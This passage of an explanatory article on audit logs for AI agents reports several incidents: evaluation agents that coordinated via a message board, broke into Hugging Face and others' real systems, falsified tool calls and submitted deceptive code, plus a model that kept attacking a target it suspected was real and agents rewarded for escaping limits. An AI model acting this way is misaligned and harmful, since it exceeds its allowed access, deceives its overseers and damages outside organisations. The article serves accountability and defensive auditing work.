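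The records also contained earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to the summary of the report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs. The log let responders connect the June alert to the right test, but they had no rule for what to do next. OpenAI has since started writing one that sets out which behaviour requires escalation.

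Stored transcripts also let OpenAI test explanations for the agents' behaviour. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that many agents looked for another way after getting stuck. OpenAI also applied newer safeguards to the old runs and reports that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is assessing its own monitor here, and it expanded that monitor after the incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a new attack.

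### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days working at OpenAI. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

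The written reasoning changed investigators' understanding of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a program would check their transcripts to see how they got each secret code they had to submit. They attacked mainly to learn how this check worked. The commands alone suggest that they wanted to steal answers to their test, but METR found that they could already calculate the codes. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

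OpenAI's report describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find or steal the solutions, although the two accounts rely on many of the same transcripts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so its account was not a response to OpenAI's. A reader who wants to know the motive has to look at how each team selected and interpreted its evidence.

METR checked how complete its evidence was, using a method other investigators could copy. The team picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but most transcripts were missing small parts, so the team estimated that they covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity. Some parts were lost when an agent's working environment reset. METR also estimates that over 7 per cent of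 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although every case it found was small and easy to spot.

Other gaps came from how OpenAI had kept the records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate these, and it checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. When OpenAI moved to a new copy of Artifactory on 6 July, the old message board was lost with the old copy. METR saw one transcript from before that date and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI told the team that nothing critical had happened in that interval, but METR had no records to check this against.

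Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so METR gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data when drafting a figure.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the attacker had "gotten approval from the board". The board consisted of other agents with no authority over Hugging Face's code. An entry that records only "approved" can mislead a reader in the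 same way.

### Anthropic's search of old runs

Anthropic discovered its breaches by searching transcripts it already had. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine 141,006 past test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

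In each case, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about how the environment was set up. The first wrong step therefore happened before the transcript began, and a search for the decisive error in the model's actions alone would have missed it. Investigators need the test's configuration as well as the record of the run.

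After the false input, the three models made different decisions. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the host it had broken into had nothing to do with the exercise. The commands up to that point would have looked much the same for all three, so a reviewer would need the written reasoning to tell an honest mistake from a decision to carry on.

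In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In a later assessment, reported by SecurityWeek, it was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5. Anthropic could revise its view only because it still had the transcripts, which had not changed.

The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic says it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts quickly, and that they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they included a January 2026 breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, the agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access matters because a company that chooses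 which records to hand over can leave out incidents it has overlooked.

### Detection delay and retention

A log with a fixed retention period is useful to an investigator only if that period is longer than the delay before somebody starts looking. The delays in the table are calculated from the published dates. Anthropic gives only the month for its two incidents, so each of those delays is a range.

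| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay in days | Retention periods that would have lost the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leak from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 | 7 days |
| Earliest breach in Anthropic's first search | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 | 30 and 60 days, and 90 days if it happened before 25 April |
| Breach that the first search missed | January | August | 182 to 242 | 30, 60, 90 and 180 days |

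If the company had deleted transcripts after 180 days, it would have lost the transcript of the January run by the end of July. It would probably never have learned of that breach, since it found the other three only by reading transcripts.

The investigation also takes time. ExploitGym's agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and METR received its fullest set of transcripts on its third visit, on 15 and 16 August. With a 30-day retention period, software would have deleted the 8 July records on 7 August, in the middle of the investigation. A retention period therefore needs an exception that stops deletion as soon as somebody suspects an incident. OpenAI did something like this on 5 July, when it took the compromised Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. But this protects only the records still in storage. OpenAI's timeline goes back to a file an agent wrote on 20 April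 and a first message on 12 May, and with a 30-day period, a copy made on 5 July would have reached back only to 5 June.

A victim's logs may expire before it learns of the breach. An organisation breached in April that kept its logs for 60 days would have had no logs of the breach left when Anthropic began sending notifications on 27 July. The developer whose model caused the damage would then hold the only remaining evidence.

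### Logs that organisations throw away

Many organisations do not keep logs long enough for such a search, or never record the events at all. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, of 450 senior IT leaders at large companies. Half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86 per cent of their logs. Two thirds said managing logs now cost more than the logs were worth. Companies that run AI also report a sharp rise in the volume of their logs, which adds to the problem.

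Dynatrace has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they lose valuable data. The figure also covers every kind of log, including huge numbers of routine messages that no investigator would need, and doesn't measure how many companies delete the records of an AI controller's commands. A more useful finding for the hall's managers is that the teams that delete logs are usually responsible for spending, while the people who need the logs after a breach work elsewhere, so nobody weighs the saving against the lost evidence.

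In another interview, Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigating employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company, but they are often gone by the time her team arrives. She says that on numerous occasions a client has promised logs, then reported three days later that it could not find them or had never stored them. Wityak also sells this kind of help and gives no count of cases, but a manager can easily test for the problem by asking for the entries from a particular morning last month.

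Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete the hall's records quickly. One entry a minute makes 525,600 a year, which would take up about 105 megabytes at 200 bytes each. Storage is a bigger concern for language-model agents, because a single transcript can run to millions of tokens.

### Causes that a transcript cannot show

Even a complete transcript doesn't establish why the model chose as it did, because its command may have had causes other than the reasoning it wrote down. In the greenhouse, GPT-4o cited historical data that it had never retrieved. Mythos 5 wrote that the year 2026 proved its surroundings were fake. This may have been why it continued, or it may have been a justification for a course that its training had already made likely, and a single transcript can't show which.

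To separate the possible causes, someone has to run the model again with one thing changed. OpenAI did this after the break-in and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. This is evidence that the test's bare setup contributed to the behaviour, and reading the July transcripts could not have provided it. But METR could not run such tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. A developer that removes a dangerous model from use loses the best way to find out why it acted as it did, unless it keeps a copy that investigators can run in isolation.

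Causes can also lie in training, months before the first logged command. OpenAI searched records of old training runs and found that agents had received rewards after breaking out of their intended limits. One agent had to make a post display a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The rewards are therefore a likely cause, but a firm answer would require retraining the model without them.

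METR's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover both, as well as whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, and that this could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would need training records and access to the model, which a log of its commands cannot replace.

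## How can an auditor trust and use the record?

The group that found the village hall at 27 °C asks for its money back, and the managers send it the log. But the operator who dismissed the alert at 09:25 has the password to the computer that stores the log, so he could have tampered with it in several ways. Before the group relies on any entry, it needs to find out whether he did.

| Change | Example | What the group would conclude |
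|---|---|---|
| Edit | He replaces "dismisses the alert" with "asks the caretaker to check" | He responded sensibly |
| Deletion | He removes the entry for 09:25 | Nobody saw the alert |
| Reordering | He moves the dismissal to before the alert | He dismissed some earlier alert |
| Fork | He keeps two versions, and sends the group the one without the dismissal | Nobody saw the alert, although the managers read otherwise |
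| Omission | He switches off logging before he dismisses the alert | Nobody saw the alert |

An auditor can use fingerprints of the entries to detect edits, deletions and reordering. If someone outside the hall holds copies of the fingerprints, the auditor can also detect a fork, meaning two conflicting versions of the record. A command that was never recorded has no fingerprint, so the auditor needs a second record from another source to find it.

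### A chain of four entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints. The table uses invented four-character codes and a log with only four entries.

| No. | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
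|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:48, reading 12.0 °C, heater 80 per cent | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:18, software alerts the operator | 7c1e | b340 |
| 3 | 09:25, operator dismisses the alert | b340 | 19fa |
| 4 | 09:26, reading 12.0 °C, heater 80 per cent | 19fa | e852 |

The software computes each fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, which links the entries in a hash chain. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every fingerprint, starting with the first entry. If the operator edits entry 3, its fingerprint becomes, say, 5d07, but entry 4 still contains the old one, 19fa, so the two don't match. If the operator deletes entry 3, entry 4 refers to a fingerprint that no entry has.

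The checking program in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, finds the first break in the log and reports whether it comes from a missing number, a wrong link or changed content. Part of a log can still be useful after a break. For example, the logging system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) lets an auditor identify the unaltered entries before the change.

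After editing entry 3, a careful operator would also write 5d07 into entry 4 and compute a new fingerprint for entry 4, say c113. Every link would then match. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, so the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users but not a rewrite by the administrator. The group could detect the operator's rewrite only if it had received e852 before he made his edit.

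Cutting off the newest entries takes even less effort. If the operator deletes entries 3 and 4, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, because every beginning of a valid chain is valid. An auditor who holds the latest fingerprint and the number of entries (e852 and 4) will notice the cut. An auditor who last received a fingerprint at 09:20 will not, because the values they hold (b340 and 2) match the shortened log. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves the same limit for a log with authenticated checkpoints, which are stored records of its length and latest fingerprint. An operator can remove entries added since the last checkpoint without being noticed, so the time between checkpoints determines how much can be removed.

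### Proving one entry without showing the others

The group needs the 09:25 entry, but the rest of the log covers other people's bookings. A Merkle tree lets the managers prove that this entry is in the log without revealing the other entries.

The software first computes a fingerprint for each entry, F1 to F4. It then combines them in pairs:

F12 = fingerprint of F1 and F2

F34 = fingerprint of F3 and F4

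root = fingerprint of F12 and F34

To prove entry 3, the managers send the group that entry with F4 and F12. The group computes F3 from the entry, then F34 from F3 and F4, then the root from F12 and F34. If the result matches a root that the group already holds, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form. The group can check this without seeing entries 1, 2 and 4. A reader could still guess a routine entry by computing the fingerprint of every likely version and looking for a match, so the software should add random characters to each entry before computing its fingerprint.

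Doubling the number of entries adds one fingerprint to the proof. A batch of 100 entries needs seven fingerprints, because six levels of pairs cover 64 entries and seven cover 128. At 32 bytes each, the seven fingerprints take up 224 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a tree-based log by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes.

These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the practice of linking records with hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later designed logs whose older entries stay protected after an intruder takes over the machine. The best-known use of Merkle trees for logging is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites.

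### Anchoring the root outside

The root protects the log only if someone outside the operator's control has a copy, and giving them one is called anchoring. The hall's software could email the root and the number of entries to the group's treasurer every hour, which would add up to less than a kilobyte of fingerprints a day. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) proposes the same combination of root and entry count for small devices, because an auditor who has both can tell when entries are missing.

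*Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a design for smart devices in which the amount that the outside party stores depends on how precisely it wants to locate tampering, not on the number of entries. The design also issues receipts for entries. The hall's operator could use a receipt for his 08:10 approval to prove that he gave it, even if the entry later disappeared.

An anchor in one person's inbox does not rule out a fork. The operator could send one root to the treasurer and another to the managers, and show each a log that matches. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) calls this a split-view attack, in which one person has verified that an entry is in the log while another has accepted a version without it. Each version passes every check, so the two people discover the fork only by comparing their roots.

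Publishing the root in one place for everyone removes this problem, but not every log needs it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several kinds of anchor in *Agent Flight Recorder*. In their view, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Two organisations that already agree on an auditor can use a public log or a time-stamping service. A public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, is worth its cost when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

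Anchoring proves that an entry existed in a particular form by a particular time, but not that it is true. The faulty thermometer's readings of 12.0 °C, for example, would pass every check.

### Deleting old entries from a bounded log

An auditor can still verify a log that keeps only its recent entries. Suppose the hall keeps only the latest two entries. Before deleting entries 1 and 2, the software records a checkpoint with the number 2 and the fingerprint b340, and sends it to the treasurer. An auditor who later receives only entries 3 and 4 finds b340 in entry 3, which shows that the remaining log starts where the deletion stopped. The later fingerprint, e852, shows that nobody has removed the newest entries.

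Without the older checkpoint, the operator could delete entry 3 as well and claim it had expired. The checkpoint should therefore also state the retention rule and the date of deletion. *TNIC* (2025), a design for a trusted network card, includes a log that supports this kind of deletion. Its "truncate" command discards all entries before a chosen number and records the new boundary in a second log. A correctly working checker will never accept a discarded entry again.

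*aiAuthZ* keeps every row and erases only the encrypted content, so an auditor can still verify the chain. With a Merkle tree, anyone who saved an entry and its proof can still check the entry against the old root after the hall has deleted its copy.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine these techniques in a recorder for agents that use software tools. It intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields. It links the entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and anchors the tree's root on a public blockchain. Each anchored root includes the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The table applies the eight fields to the hall's 09:40 entry.

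| Field | What it holds | The hall at 09:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action that the controller proposed | Heater 75 per cent, fan on |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their version and the verdicts | Fan rule: breach, exception applies |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and the request they saw | Operator, 08:10, with the wording of the request |
| Execution | The exact command sent | Heater 75 per cent, fan on |
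| Effects | What changed, or the error | Both devices confirmed; 18.3 °C at 09:41 |
| Context provenance | The sources used and the environment | Thermometer readings; the real hall, not a simulation |
| Code provenance | The versions of the program and its tools | Fingerprint of the controller's program |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked, and with what authority | None |

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning varies between model versions and raises privacy and property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. METR needed this kind of evidence to explain the attack on Hugging Face, and an organisation that wants it would have to store it separately.

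Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder on simulated agent activity, each adding one layer to the last. They measured time and storage over 30 runs of 10,000 events. To test detection, they edited, deleted, reordered or forked entries at ten positions in a log of the same length.

| Version | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits found (per cent) | Deletions found (per cent) | Reordering found (per cent) | Forks found (per cent) |
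|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 | 512 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 | 512 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

None of the versions raised a false alarm. The hash chain missed one position in ten, which was the final entry, because no later entry contains that entry's fingerprint. The Merkle batches did not miss it because each finished batch includes its last entry. The 10,000 events in this test filled exactly 100 batches, but an entry in an unfinished batch would not have this protection. Only anchoring exposed forks. An operator who recomputes the chain after an edit in effect creates a fork.

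The full recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The plain log alone took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Preparing an anchor took up to about 30 milliseconds at the end of a batch, but software can do this in the background.

Protecting a slow controller's record takes little storage, and anchoring it can be cheap. With the full protection, the hall's 262,800 entries from six months take only about 135 megabytes, so storage alone still does not force the hall to keep a short record. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring costs 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network, or about 6 dollars for the hall's six months. At their estimate for the main Ethereum blockchain, the same anchors would cost about 18,000 dollars.

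The eight fields also made the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in which a harmful document misled an agent, then looked for the rule check on the resulting command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, and a search for the request that led from one agent to another returned 13. Only one match was correct in each case. Searches by field found exactly the right entries both times. The version with fields but no fingerprints did equally well, so this benefit comes from the structure of the entries rather than the cryptography. They wrote the searches themselves and compared them only with a plain text log, so the gain over a good commercial audit tool may be smaller.

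The recorder cannot guarantee a complete record, because it never receives actions that bypass it. It also cannot guarantee that entries are true if the machine writes them after an intruder has taken control. Older entries are safe only up to the last anchored root, and the hall would need 100 minutes to fill a batch of 100 entries, so it should use smaller batches. An operator can also delay anchoring on purpose, so somebody outside has to watch for delays. If the operator loses the entries themselves, the roots prove only that a log once existed.

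### Events that never reached the log

Suppose the managers claim that the fan never stopped in January while an alarm was awaiting approval. If the controller had switched the fan off once during such a wait without logging it, the log would be the same as if the claim were true, including its fingerprints and signatures. Either accepting or rejecting the claim could therefore be wrong, so an auditor who has only this log should call the claim undecidable.

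*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this argument. If a breach could happen without changing any record that the audited party doesn't control, no reliable procedure can confirm that there were no breaches, though a single well-documented breach is enough to refute a claim that there were none.

A meter on the fan's power cable that reports directly to the managers could provide independent evidence. The auditor would compare its readings with the log. If the fan stopped drawing power while the log shows it running, the log is missing a command or the fan failed. If the log contains a "fan on" command but the fan drew no power, the command failed or somebody invented the entry.

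Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that agents rarely have an equivalent of this meter. None of the 16 frameworks they examined for running agents keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They also found entries missing from the records of SWE-agent, a widely used program that lets a model work on software. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 365 unaltered records from five agent programs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

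They then modified another program, aider, so that it wrote false records while it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model never wrote in another 14. The program's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody changed the false records after aider wrote them.

A ledger outside the program exposed all 28. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the program and the model, where it copied every request and reply. A second recorder logged each process that started and each file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the program's record to find omissions and additions.

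In their strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any records existed. The software found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, and it correctly reported that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from 15 of them. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. False alarms fell to 1 when the researchers allowed more exceptions, some of which they had added after reading the records.

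A model that had access to the comparison rules also tried to get false entries accepted. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the rules required only that the sentence appear somewhere in the record. The researchers then let each sentence in the ledger match only one sentence in the record, and the next 50 attempts failed.

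### Records from the operating system

Dai and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the program changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached the model. The false result appeared in the program's record and in the ledger of messages to the model. But the operating system had separately recorded the code that the test returned when it finished, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

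An application's record contains the user's request, the tool descriptions and the model's replies. The operating system records the files a program opens, the processes it starts and its network connections. *AgentSight* (2025) uses small kernel programs, like those in Galletta's BPFence, to collect both kinds of evidence from outside the agent, including the agent's encrypted messages.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, compared the application's record with the operating system's record on 4,047 agent sessions, some of which contained planted attacks. They trained or prompted ten detectors with each record alone and with both, then tested them on types of attack absent from their training material and examples. Seven of the ten did best with both records. For one of them, AUC rose from 75.0 per cent with the better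 single record to 85.0 per cent with both. However, the highest AUC overall, 92.2 per cent, came from a small language model that read only the operating system's record.

Which record is better depends on the type of attack. The table gives the detectors' average AUC for three types, when they had trained on similar attacks.

| Attack | Application record (per cent) | Operating-system record (per cent) | Both (per cent) |
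|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data through a log file | 58.6 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| Planting instructions in text that the agent retrieves | 90.6 | 70.3 | 92.7 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 68.7 | 70.1 | 83.4 |

In the first attack, neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying appears in the agent's transcript. The second attack changes only text, which leaves no distinctive trace in the operating system.

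An operating-system record is harder to read because it is long and shows little about purpose. King and colleagues collected about 3,500 events per session. To tie each event to the right session, they ran every session in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own recorder. In a check of 30 sessions, none of the 8,240 events ended up in another session's record. This setup does not cover agents that run inside desktop applications or directly on a shared machine. The recorder also ran in the same container as the agent, so the agent could in principle interfere with it. An operating-system record is therefore independent only if the agent cannot control the part of the system that writes it.

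### How an audit proceeds

An auditor first has to turn a general assurance into a claim that can be checked against records. Yue Zhao and colleagues ask for four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, managers might say, "The fan only runs with a hot heater when somebody has approved it." A checkable version would be that, under version 2 of the rules, an operator's earlier approval covered every minute in January when the fan ran with the heater above 50 per cent. Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's logging requirement does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

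In a worked example with invented records, a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor has the agent's log, an authorisation server's record of approvals, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. The server has no approval for one delivered email, and the only confirmation is one that the agent's own chat window recorded. If the server's record is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim, because the confirmation proves only that someone or something clicked under a user's account.

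For another email, the server's log from that hour is missing, so the verdict is undecidable and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate fault. Finally, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three. Either the agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which program sends each email.

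An auditor can also choose a single case and ask the organisation to reconstruct it from start to finish. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes doing this regularly, with 72 hours as a possible starting limit. The file needs four parts:

- the input, output, action and any human changes, with times
- the version of the system in force, its instructions and settings, and who approved them
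- the information that shaped the outcome, and its sources
- the person responsible, the checks they made and any later changes

An auditor checking the hall might pick 09:40 on a random day in January and ask for the record. If the managers can produce the readings and command but not the version of the controller's program, they have found a weakness before it matters in a dispute. The Regulatory Review treats an incomplete file as a control weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

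Such an exercise may be harder for a large organisation. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that, months after launching a chatbot, receives a complaint from a customer who followed its mortgage advice. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, prompts and settings in use when the chatbot gave the advice, and the approvals behind them. In many organisations, these are scattered across experiment records, software-release logs, configuration files and emails, which makes them hard to put in order.

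An auditor can learn little from one case about how often something goes wrong. If 1 per cent of entries are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. But if only one of January's 44,640 minutes contains a breach, a sample of 300 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore have a program check every entry against the fan rule, and use the sample for work that takes a person's time, such as comparing entries with the power meter or asking operators about their approvals.

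The auditor should obtain the root before drawing the cases, then check that each entry belongs to that root. If the managers learn which cases the auditor has chosen before they hand over a root, they can alter those entries to look better.

An auditor can look for gaps by counting entries. The hall's controller should produce one entry a minute, or 1,440 a day, so a day with 1,420 entries has 20 missing minutes. The controller may have hung, or somebody may have removed the entries and renumbered the rest. The meter can show whether the heater's power changed in those minutes.

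An outside auditor also needs permission to read the evidence. The root and a Merkle proof are useless without the entry, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that putting roots on a blockchain does not make the entries available. The parties have to agree beforehand who stores the entries and who may read them. Yue Zhao and colleagues advise organisations that buy AI agents to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain the records, and which of those records are written by something other than the agent.

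### How well audits find faults

There is little direct evidence about how well complete audits work. Yue Zhao and colleagues did not test their proposed method, and The Regulatory Review reports no results from proof drills. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents is a rare real-world example of outside access, but the transcripts were incomplete.

The best measurements come from Dai and colleagues, who gave agents' records to three language models and asked what had gone wrong. They also removed, changed or added one piece of text in each of 115 records and asked whether somebody had tampered with the record. Human volunteers read the same records, three per record.

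| Reader | Named the fault in the run (per cent) | Called altered records altered (per cent) | Called unaltered records altered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74 | 85 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 49 | 20 |
| Majority of three people | Not comparable | 37 | 10 |

The two models that were best at naming the fault missed half of the alterations. Gemini detected more, but also flagged two in five genuine records as suspicious. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so the result does not show how well professional auditors would do. The researchers had refined the alterations until another model could not reliably detect them even when comparing them with the original, so clumsier tampering might be easier to detect.

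The models also overestimated the support for their answers. Claude classed 87 per cent of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 69 per cent. Gemini classed 96 per cent of its passages this way, but the true figure was 41 per cent. An auditor who asks a model to review a log should therefore check separately who wrote each passage the model cites.

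Giving the models the outside ledger as well hardly changed how often they named the fault. The researchers did not ask the models to look for alterations using the ledger, so the high detection rates were achieved by the software that compared the two records line by line.

Yue Zhao and colleagues propose a direct test of auditors that nobody has yet run. Researchers would plant known breaches in a complete set of records, then remove fields or whole entries and sign the shortened log again. They would count the auditors' correct verdicts, false accusations, and correct answers of "undecidable". The hall's managers could try a small version by removing one approval from a copy of last week's log, recomputing the chain, and asking their auditor to check the copy.

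## How long should the record be kept, and what does it expose about people?

An auditor can check only the entries that the hall's managers still have, so the managers need to decide when to delete them. A long record helps auditors, but it is usually worse for the people whose habits it describes. In EU law, the AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long an organisation may keep data about identifiable people.

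### The legal minimum

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A controller that only warms a village hall probably falls outside both groups, but one that acts as a safety component in a town's heating supply would count under Annex III.

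The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

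Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide to record-keeping from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reprints both articles.

Anthropic's late discovery of its January breach showed that records may need to be kept for longer than six months. A draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, allows for this kind of delay: where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify and attribute the harm.

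These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that systems in service before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

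### Two unfinished standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. As of October 2026, the only harmonised standard for the AI Act covered quality management, so there was none for logging.

Two logging standards are in preparation. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical basis and EN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was in final draft and EN 18229-1 was out for comment. The standards catalogue lists planned European publication dates of June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970 and May 2027 for EN 18229-1, only months before the first high-risk rules apply.

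The drafts leave the retention period largely to each organisation but require it to explain its choices. Under the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the technical documentation must justify any limits on storage or privacy grounds, include a retention policy, and specify what the system does if the log's memory fills up, such as silently dropping the oldest entries.

The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur, such as the hall's thermometer sticking at 12.0 °C while the heater ran at 80 per cent. A log that saves space by writing an entry only when a reading changes would contain nothing about this fault, unless the software also recorded that a change was missing.

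VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises earlier drafts and interprets them as reserving long-term storage for logs that an organisation needs for regulatory or legal purposes, so other logs can be deleted sooner. VDE is a German technical association that sells consulting on the subject.

### What heating commands reveal

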